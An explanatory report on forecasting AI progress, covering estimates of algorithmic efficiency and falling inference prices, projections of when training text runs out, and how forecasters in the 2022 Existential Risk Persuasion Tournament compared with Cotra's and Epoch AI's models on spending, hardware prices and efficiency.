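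*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, offers another explanation. They removed innovations one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them together overstated the advantage over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. The predicted advantage was 21.7-fold, and the measured one was 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier study of language models.

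They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a correction in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Both changes save more as compute grows, so at 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

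If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single yearly rate of efficiency improvement is misleading. Suppose an innovation's advantage grows in proportion to C^δ, where C is training compute. If compute grows by a factor of g a year, the measured efficiency gain grows by a factor of g^δ a year even if nobody invents anything. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger Transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. They use a historical compute growth rate of 4.1× a year, which implies that δ is about 0.35. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over a slightly older Transformer, so by that comparison there is no yearly progress.

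Whether efficiency gains depend on scale matters when compute growth slows, as the evidence on chips and money suggests it will. If compute growth falls from 4.1× to 2.5× a year, a forecaster who treats efficiency gains as independent of scale would still multiply by 1.63 and get effective compute growing 4.1× a year. If the gains depend on scale, they fall to 2.5^0.35, or about 1.4× a year, and effective compute grows only 3.4× a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats the gains as independent. It multiplies 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10× a year. It also attributes the algorithmic gains largely to many small improvements, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

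The case for scale-dependence is good but not conclusive. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs less than 10^17, so the result for 2023 relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The two large changes still account for most of the gain even if the estimated difference in scaling is off by 25%, but more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also allowed for changes in how performance scales with compute and found the effect negligible. This is weaker evidence against scale-dependence than it sounds, because later models are usually larger, so historical data can hardly separate the effects of date and size.

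*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's error by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 is small by current standards, and this rate of 2.5× a year is much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' results would suggest.

### The falling price of using a model

Training efficiency affects the cost of making a model, but users pay for inference, the computation a finished model performs each time it answers. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which is a 13-fold drop each year, or a halving every three months or slightly longer.

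*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell by a factor of more than 80 per year, which is far from the average the paper reports.

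Prices can fall without any gain in training efficiency, because chips get cheaper, companies accept thinner margins, or developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for much longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute by a factor of ten this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

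*The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, tried to isolate the algorithmic part. It used open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and removed the effect of better hardware, about 1.3× a year. The remaining gain on GPQA Diamond was 3.2× a year (90% interval: 1.5× to 6.8×), which is close to several of the training estimates and about a quarter of Roodman's headline rate.

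Buyers may benefit even less. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a given quality of model fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which probably explains much of the difference between their estimates. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Dropping those whose questions may have leaked into training data moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, though it barely changed the ranking of models.

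### Why the measures disagree

Tadepalli needed a rate of efficiency progress to study whether AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In his model, efficiency is the amount of research work that a unit of inference compute delivers on tasks AI can already do. No published estimate measures quite that, so he combined four:

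| Evidence | Gain per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for ImageNet | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Gains for language models that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | 1/6 |

The weighted average is about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Three of the four estimates agree well. The low one counts only improvements a developer would keep without using more compute, and implies a halving time of nearly eight years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to credit algorithms with gains that appear only at larger scale.

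The choice of efficiency estimate can determine whether an explosion is possible in Tadepalli's model, which requires efficiency to at least double with each doubling of cumulative research effort. He estimates that it doubles 1.07 times, just above the threshold. Using only the scale-independent gains would lower that number to about 0.1, while using the 6× a year from combined benchmarks would raise it to about 2.1. An explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all his other inputs together.

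### Forecasting a rate that nobody observes

Forecasters can count chips and read company accounts, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from capability and compute, so errors in either lead to errors in the estimated rate of improvement. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute. If that overestimate had grown from zero to a factor of three over two years, a measured efficiency gain of 6× a year would imply a true gain of about 10× (6 × √3). Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their field, and ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024.

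What developers optimize for also changes. One estimate equates the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models use much more computation per answer. A measure based on pre-training error would miss that gain, and a benchmark of mathematics problems might overstate its value for other work. Forecasters have made serious mistakes in estimating algorithmic progress before, including Ajeya Cotra in her 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

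AI systems now also help with the research that makes AI more efficient, so the process behind the historical trend is changing. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. That measures programming output, though, and improving a coding tool doesn't necessarily make training more efficient.

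Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the benchmark-combining method described above. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

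Faster progress could also be temporary. AI may be much better at improving code that researchers can test quickly than at designing new architectures, which take expensive training runs to evaluate. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The whole run then needs 50.5% of the original compute, so its efficiency has just under doubled, and further work on the improved process can save almost nothing. A forecaster who extended the trend from this period would overestimate later progress, unless AI also began to improve the other process.

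## Will AI run out of training data?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training quadruples each year. If both trends continue, a training run that uses the usual method will eventually need more text than people have published.

Researchers at Epoch AI predicted in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In their 2024 revision, they forecast the year in which a single training run would use the whole stock of public human text. The median is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The team expected developers to find ways around the shortage, so the date is not a forecast of when AI progress will end.

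### How large is the stock?

The 2024 estimate starts with the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can find. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages (95% interval 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in each quantity and report a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

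They then adjust the stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to be useful, so they assume, based on filtering experiments, that developers can use 10% to 40% of it. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the team treats as multiplying the stock by 3 to 5. With middle values, 510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 gives about 400 trillion tokens. The team's summary gives a rougher figure of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Both totals include about four uses of each usable token, so the distinct text amounts to perhaps 75 to 100 trillion tokens.

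The 2022 version estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, because it assumed that roughly half of such text would be curated material such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated text, and that repeating data a few times does little harm. Datasets had been growing 2.4× a year, and at that rate a stock 30 times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which accounts for nearly all of the shift in the projected date from 2024 to 2028. The range of dates is fairly narrow even though the size of the stock is so uncertain, because the tenfold gap between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens is only 2.6 years of growth.

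### How much text does a training run need?

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave them equal weight. One projection extends the historical growth of 2.4× a year, which they fitted to about 80 language models, from a starting point of about 10 trillion tokens. The other derives the size of the dataset from a forecast of training compute, using a scaling law known as Chinchilla. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write the law as

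*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset become, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to experiments.

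Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget can have more parameters or more tokens, but not both. The error is lowest when D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents are similar, so both D and N grow roughly as the square root of compute. For dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², and therefore

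*N = √(C/120) and D = √(20C/6)*

For the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this gives about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. If compute grows 5× a year, the data requirement grows by √5, or about 2.2×, a year. Counting from mid-2025, a run would need 300 trillion tokens after about two and a half years, at the end of 2027.

Developers often "overtrain", using more tokens per parameter than the standard ratio to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about ten times the standard ratio. The table applies different ratios to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and shows when later runs would need 300 trillion tokens.

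| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Date if compute grows 5× a year | Date if compute grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | end of 2027 | late 2029 |
| 100 | 0.9 trillion | 91 trillion | end of 2026 | early 2028 |
| 200 | 0.65 trillion | 129 trillion | mid-2026 | spring 2027 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 trillion | 408 trillion | already passed | already passed |

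The developer's choice of ratio can therefore matter as much as the growth of compute. Villalobos and colleagues likewise found that overtraining by a factor of 5 moved their projected date for running out of data to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. They thought even a factor of 100 could be profitable, depending on how demand responds to better models.

These dates are probably somewhat early, because the calculation treats all training compute as pre-training. If half of it went to reinforcement learning, the 41 trillion tokens would fall to 29 trillion and the date would be five months later. Many runs are also much smaller. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which implies at most 18 trillion tokens each at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, or 58 trillion if they were overtrained as much as Llama. The ratio of 20 is approximate,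 and Lovelace and colleagues note that it varies between studies.

### Getting more from the same text

A developer who runs out of new text can still make the model larger. In the scaling law, this shrinks A/N^α but leaves B/D^β unchanged, so the error approaches a floor of E + B/D^β. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the floor for 300 trillion tokens equals the error of a balanced run with about 100 times more compute. A balanced run on 300 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, so one that matched the floor would take about 3 × 10^30. The largest run would use close to that much by the end of 2030 if compute grew 5× a year. However, approaching the floor by enlarging only the model would take far more compute, with diminishing returns.

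According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a developer with plenty of compute can change not only model size but also the number of passes over the data and the regularisation, meaning the settings that discourage a model from memorising its training text. The standard result on repeated passes comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises it, training on the same text up to about four times is almost as useful as training on fresh text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and the gains end at 40.

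In the formula from that study, extra passes eventually become useless but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that they do become harmful, and that each additional pass does more damage than the one before. In its simplest form, their correction adds a penalty to the scaling law:

*penalty = P × R × N/U*

R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of distinct tokens and P is a fitted constant. Repetition harms larger models more because they memorise more easily. In one test, with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the optimal choice under the uncorrected Chinchilla law was a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. Under the full version of the new law, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes. The second model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the first (lower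 is better).

This result does not undermine the assumption that repeating data multiplies the stock by 3 to 5. The test had more than four parameters per distinct token, while a run with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion distinct tokens has about 0.05. If the formula holds at that scale, training on the same data a few times should harm the model only slightly.

Kim and colleagues looked for the best result they could get from 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe, which already repeats its data, would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. A gain of that size would delay exhaustion by about two years if compute grew 5× a year. But the stock of text is more than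 a million times larger than the dataset in their main experiments, and the method relies on using much more compute per token.

### Synthetic text and other sources

AI can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than the largest known training run would need under the standard ratio. But the quality of the text is a problem, because a model trained on the output of earlier models can lose the rarer features of human writing. Over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

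Mixing synthetic and human text works better than using either alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on natural text, and training only on textbook-style synthetic text gave clearly worse results. Synthetic text of this kind can therefore add to the supply of human text but not replace it. It is not yet known whether the gain is as large for frontier models, which are hundreds of times bigger.

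Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, and judged that too little to prevent a shortage of training data. Social media platforms hold roughly a quadrillion tokens of private text, and messaging apps hold another quadrillion. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate users' privacy on a huge scale, and the text belongs to competing companies.

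Developers are also buying printed books. According to a July 2026 Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, AI companies have been ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time, and booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. At 80,000 words each, a million books contain about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 0.25% of a 41-trillion-token dataset. Such purchases make sense for improving the quality of training data, but they add little to its quantity.

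Shortages can be much worse in particular languages and subjects. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, and that Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national AI datasets. If that share holds for text, the indexed web has about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. Chinese developers can also train on English, but this helps more with general skills than with knowledge recorded only in Chinese.

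### Learning from tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning relies less on human writing. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts become the training data, so a developer can produce more by using more compute. This works best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond the human examples it started from.

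Developers still need suitable tasks to train models on. Companies build training environments out of real software and pay specialists for demonstrations, according to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Skills learned this way seem to transfer only weakly to other kinds of work. Data on coding is abundant, but there is much less that demonstrates good judgement about which research to pursue. If transfer stays weak, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research before they can automate it.

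This makes "running out of data" a less useful description than it was in 2022. A developer could have far more programming exercises than it can use and still lack examples of how a good researcher chooses an experiment. Estimates of the number of tokens on the web don't measure that kind of shortage.

### Have developers already met the limit?

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their datasets, but a rough calculation suggests some would already have to repeat text. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion tokens. If a fifth of them are usable, that leaves 26 trillion, while the largest known training run would need 41 trillion at the standard ratio. Companies that collect their own web data have more text available.

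Forethought judges that limited data is already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. It thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the benchmark record. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models, so if a data shortage held back pre-training, other improvements more than made up for it.

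Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers spent vastly more on compute than on data, and expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the training-data company Snorkel AI tripled its valuation within a year to more than $3.5 billion, while its revenue grew 18-fold. Demand for specialised data is rising fast, but with AI capital spending close to $1 trillion a year, there is no sign of a reversal.

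### What have forecasting panels said?

Few panels have forecast the supply of training data directly. Some participants in the 2022 XPT expected a shortage of text to keep language models small, and gave this as a reason for low forecasts of training costs. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* reports that researchers in the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which had 738 respondents, named work on training sets among the biggest factors in AI progress, along with hardware costs and better algorithms. This is little evidence about whether the supply of data will run short.

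LEAP has concentrated on inputs other than training data. The main input forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) are about electricity and private investment. The panel's organisers came closest to asking about data in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when they asked what would enable or block artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040. The highlights published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* give the panel's expected dates for AGI but not its answers to that question, so they don't show how seriously the panel takes data as an obstacle.

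In 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt AI scaling. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, mainly because better software achieves the same results with less data and researchers can reuse a dataset in many experiments. It is less confident about the years before such an explosion, when developers are still trying to automate AI research and may depend on human examples that nobody has yet recorded.

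## What did superforecasters and experts predict in the 2022 tournament?

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast spending on the largest AI training run, the price of computing hardware and the efficiency of algorithms. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by about 9% a year until 2050. Trend modellers assumed much faster growth, and differences in question wording explain little of the gap.

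### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, partly to see whether people with opposing views about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the institute, though some accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts included specialists in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change, and people who study existential risk in general.

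Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They argued in writing within teams, and each team summarised its arguments in a document called a rationale. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it can't reward someone for being right when the whole group is wrong.

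*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words over four months, but neither group changed the other's views much on existential threats. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no outcome would soon prove them wrong. Discussion changed the spending forecasts more. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and came down, while the superforecasters rose only slightly. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

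### The three questions

| Input | Question | Forecasts for the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" | 2024, 2030, 2050 |
| Hardware price | The lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS on a processor in wide use | 2024, 2030, 2050 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | "By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet classification have improved over AlexNet" | 2024, 2030 |

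One GFLOPS is a billion FLOP per second. The number of FLOP a dollar buys also depends on how long the buyer runs the chip, so Hadshar had to convert these answers before comparing them with other forecasts.

Each participant gave a median and the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles for each date. The intervals below run from the group's median answer for the 5th percentile to its median answer for the 95th, so they show how uncertain a typical participant was, not how much the participants disagreed.

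The tournament had 172 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, but only 31 or 32 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answered each of the three questions about inputs. About six of those experts specialised in AI, which is too few to analyse separately, so the "expert" forecasts below come from experts of every kind. About a third of the experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general. A difference between superforecasters and experts is therefore weak evidence of what AI specialists thought in 2022.

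### The forecasts beside two models

Hadshar compared the XPT forecasts with the inputs to two models of when transformative AI might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the first in 2020 and updated it in August 2022, while the tournament was still running. Some XPT teams cited her report. Epoch AI published the second, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* covers the comparison with that model.

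| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest run | $35 million in 2024 ($10–70 million) | $60 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 8.6% (6.4–11%) | 5.7–19.5% | 32% | 34–91% |
| The same growth as a doubling time | 8.4 years (6.7–11.2) | 3.9–12.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1–2.4 years |
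| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 (3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18) | – | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | – |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 4.1 years (2.6–7.5) | – | 2.5 years | – |
| Halving time of compute needed for a fixed result | 1.6 years (1.5–3.4) | 1.3–2.0 years | 2–3.5 years | 0.5–1.4 years |

The XPT ranges are 90% intervals and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals. Epoch AI's model had no hardware input that matched the XPT question.

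Hadshar inferred the growth rates for spending from XPT participants' forecasts for 2024 and 2050, since nobody forecast a rate directly. The superforecasters' rate, a doubling every 8.4 years, implies that they expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. The same calculation gives about $50 million for the low end of the 2050 interval and $1 billion for the high end. A typical superforecaster thus saw only about a 5% chance that the largest training run of 2050 would cost more than $1 billion, the sum Cotra had expected a developer to spend by 2025.

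The inferred range of 6.4% to 11% a year is too narrow because it pairs low 2024 forecasts with low 2050 forecasts, and high with high. Measured from the 2024 median of $35 million, the 2050 interval implies growth of roughly 1% to 14% a year. Even 14% is less than half the low end of Epoch AI's range.

### Why participants expected slow growth in spending

According to one team's rationale, forecasters with low estimates applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current projects. Those with high estimates started from what developers might eventually afford, such as a technology company's budget or the share of national output spent on past megaprojects.

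The main argument for low forecasts was that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years. Teams noted that Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, was in the same range as AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017. But with so few models, the trend depends heavily on the starting point. The same teams put GPT-3, from 2020, at $4.6 million, which implies that costs grew by nearly 50% a year between 2020 and 2022.

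Some participants also argued that the earlier trend could not last. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. One team calculated that if this continued, spending would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. The team was right to reject that extrapolation, but spending could still rise far above $300 million, the superforecasters' median for 2050, before the trend ended. Cotra capped spending on a single run at 1% of the output of the largest national economy. For the United States in 2022, that was about $250 billion, more than 800 times the superforecasters' median.

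Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022, and one team thought the days of "easy money" might be over. Some participants thought that researchers had been spending to show off and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. Others expected developers to build systems from many modules, each needing only a modest training run. A forecaster with this view could expect total spending on AI to rise steeply while the largest single experiment stayed cheap.

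Participants also expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to offset the growth of models. Both reduce the cost of a given result, but developers can spend the savings on training larger models, as they had done until then.

Participants who forecast higher spending cited competition between rich companies, the money developers would earn as AI became more useful, and the chance of a national or international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. One forecaster gave extremely high figures for 2050 because AI might cause explosive economic growth.

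### How much of the spending gap comes from wording

Cotra's starting level of spending, $1 billion, is almost 30 times the superforecasters' $35 million, but her figure is for 2025 and theirs is for 2024. She assumed that spending would double about every six months until 2025, which implies about $250 million in 2024, or about seven times the superforecasters' figure.

Cotra also expected the most expensive run at any time to be unreleased, and guessed that such runs were two to eight times larger than the largest published ones. The XPT question covered unreleased models too, but Hadshar found no sign that forecasters had accounted for them. The tournament's list of arguments for low forecasts includes the possibility that the most expensive experiments will stay secret, but secrecy would not reduce their cost. If the superforecasters considered only published models, correcting for that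 could close much of the remaining gap.

Cotra's view moved closer to the superforecasters' in 2022, when she wrote that a fall in technology shares had made a billion-dollar training run by 2025 a little less likely. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* uses $650 million for 2025, halfway between her main forecast of $1 billion and her conservative one of $300 million.

Epoch AI based its $60 million figure for 2023 on an estimate of GPT-4's training cost that nobody had made when the XPT closed. If GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, as Epoch AI estimated, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it.

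The gap in growth rates is harder to explain this way, since the XPT question and both models concern the cost of the largest run over similar periods. Cotra did make one assumption that the XPT question lacked. She asked what a company would pay if it had already spent $1 billion on a run and saw a chance of building a transformative model. She reasoned as follows:

1. Large technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large, close to $1 trillion.
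2. A company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100–500 billion.
3. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final training run.
4. A developer could therefore spend about $100 billion on that compute by 2040.

Spending would have to double roughly every two years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. Cotra expected growth to slow after that, as spending approached her cap. Someone who doubted that companies would ever expect such a large payoff from AI could accept her arithmetic and still forecast much lower spending. Better data on past training costs can only partly resolve this disagreement, because it is about what AI will be worth.

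Epoch AI based its range on historical data, and the growth it assumed was not especially fast. Hadshar also quotes researcher Ben Cottier's estimate that the cost of final training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from 2009 to 2022. That is a tripling every year, while the top of Epoch AI's range is less than a doubling. The superforecasters were therefore predicting an abrupt slowdown even compared with Epoch AI's range, which was already below Cottier's estimate.

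### Hardware prices

Cotra's 2022 estimate of how many FLOP a dollar would buy was about five times the superforecasters'. This is mainly because the XPT question specified a chip's initial retail price, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies' discounts, which she put at a factor of two to three. Her estimate was also for a year later. After adjusting for both differences, the remaining gap is at most about a factor of two.

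Cotra's figure had risen almost tenfold since 2020. She had originally based it on an NVIDIA chip released in 2018, whose successor delivered two to three times as much performance per dollar. She had also overlooked the discounts and assumed that developers used a third of a chip's peak speed, when about half had become normal.

Out-of-date information affected the XPT forecasts as well. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an old Wikipedia article that the question referred to, so they predicted future prices higher than those chipmakers had already achieved. The group median for 2024 therefore partly reflects how many participants checked the source.

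The forecasts also diverge over time. A halving time of 4.1 years makes hardware about 80 times cheaper over 26 years, while Cotra's 2.5 years makes it about 1,350 times cheaper. Part of this 17-fold difference again comes from the XPT question, which covered processors in general and so gave participants no reason to include gains from chips designed specifically for AI. Cotra expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from such chips, combining a threefold saving from keeping memory closer to the processor with a twofold saving from less precise arithmetic. Without that gain, the difference is about threefold.

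The remaining disagreement is mostly about new technologies such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. Cotra thought one of these technologies would probably keep prices falling. Some XPT participants agreed, but others expected physical limits to slow progress, or feared that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would raise prices. Neither side had much evidence about the 2040s. Cotra called her hardware forecasts the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", and said a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

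### Algorithmic efficiency

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Their median implies that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in her forecast. Epoch AI expected even faster progress, with a halving time of 0.5 to 1.4 years.

The XPT forecasts differ from Cotra's mainly because the XPT question covered only image recognition, whereas Cotra wanted the rate for a transformative model. She began with the same kind of evidence, including the AlexNet comparison, and then lengthened the halving times, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards a transformative model in the same way.

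Cotra gave no formula for this adjustment, so Hadshar estimated one. If Cotra's range began at 14 months before the adjustment and 24 months after it, she multiplied by about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' median gives 2.7 years, which is in the middle of Cotra's range, so the two forecasts agree when both are adjusted.

The question's wording explains much less of the difference from Epoch AI, which relied partly on a study of ImageNet, the same task as in the XPT question. That study, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, appeared in December 2022, after the tournament had closed. But the superforecasters also expected slower progress than the older evidence available to them suggested. One team extended the known trend and got a total efficiency gain over AlexNet of 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030, which is growth of about 26-fold between those dates.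 The superforecasters' median implies growth of only about 13-fold over the same period.

Participants gave several reasons to expect efficiency gains to slow. The public leaderboard that tracked ImageNet efficiency had received no new entries, and researchers seemed more interested in building very large models than in training small ones with little compute. Some thought that learning to classify images well must require a minimum amount of compute, or that such rapid growth would revert to the mean. Others replied that efficiency would matter more as developers ran short of compute, and one team's summary concluded that "no one seems to know."

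Most of these reasons are specific to ImageNet. Researchers might lose interest in an old image benchmark while making rapid progress on language models, so a low forecast on this question does not imply a low forecast for AI algorithms in general.

The experts expected slightly faster progress than the superforecasters, at 0.15 to 0.23 orders of magnitude a year compared with 0.09 to 0.2. Hadshar gives two versions of Epoch AI's range. The first, 0.21 to 0.65, slightly overlaps the experts' range, although Hadshar says that Epoch AI's range does not overlap with either group's. The second, 0.35 to 0.75, overlaps with neither. On spending, both groups' ranges are entirely below Epoch AI's.

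### What the forecasts imply for training compute

The superforecasters' answers on spending and hardware prices together imply a forecast of training compute. For 2024, the implied forecast is $35 million × 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. After that, the superforecasters expected spending to grow 1.09× a year and FLOP per dollar to grow 1.18× a year, which implies that training compute grows about 1.3× a year. Epoch AI's measured trend for frontier models is 5× a year.

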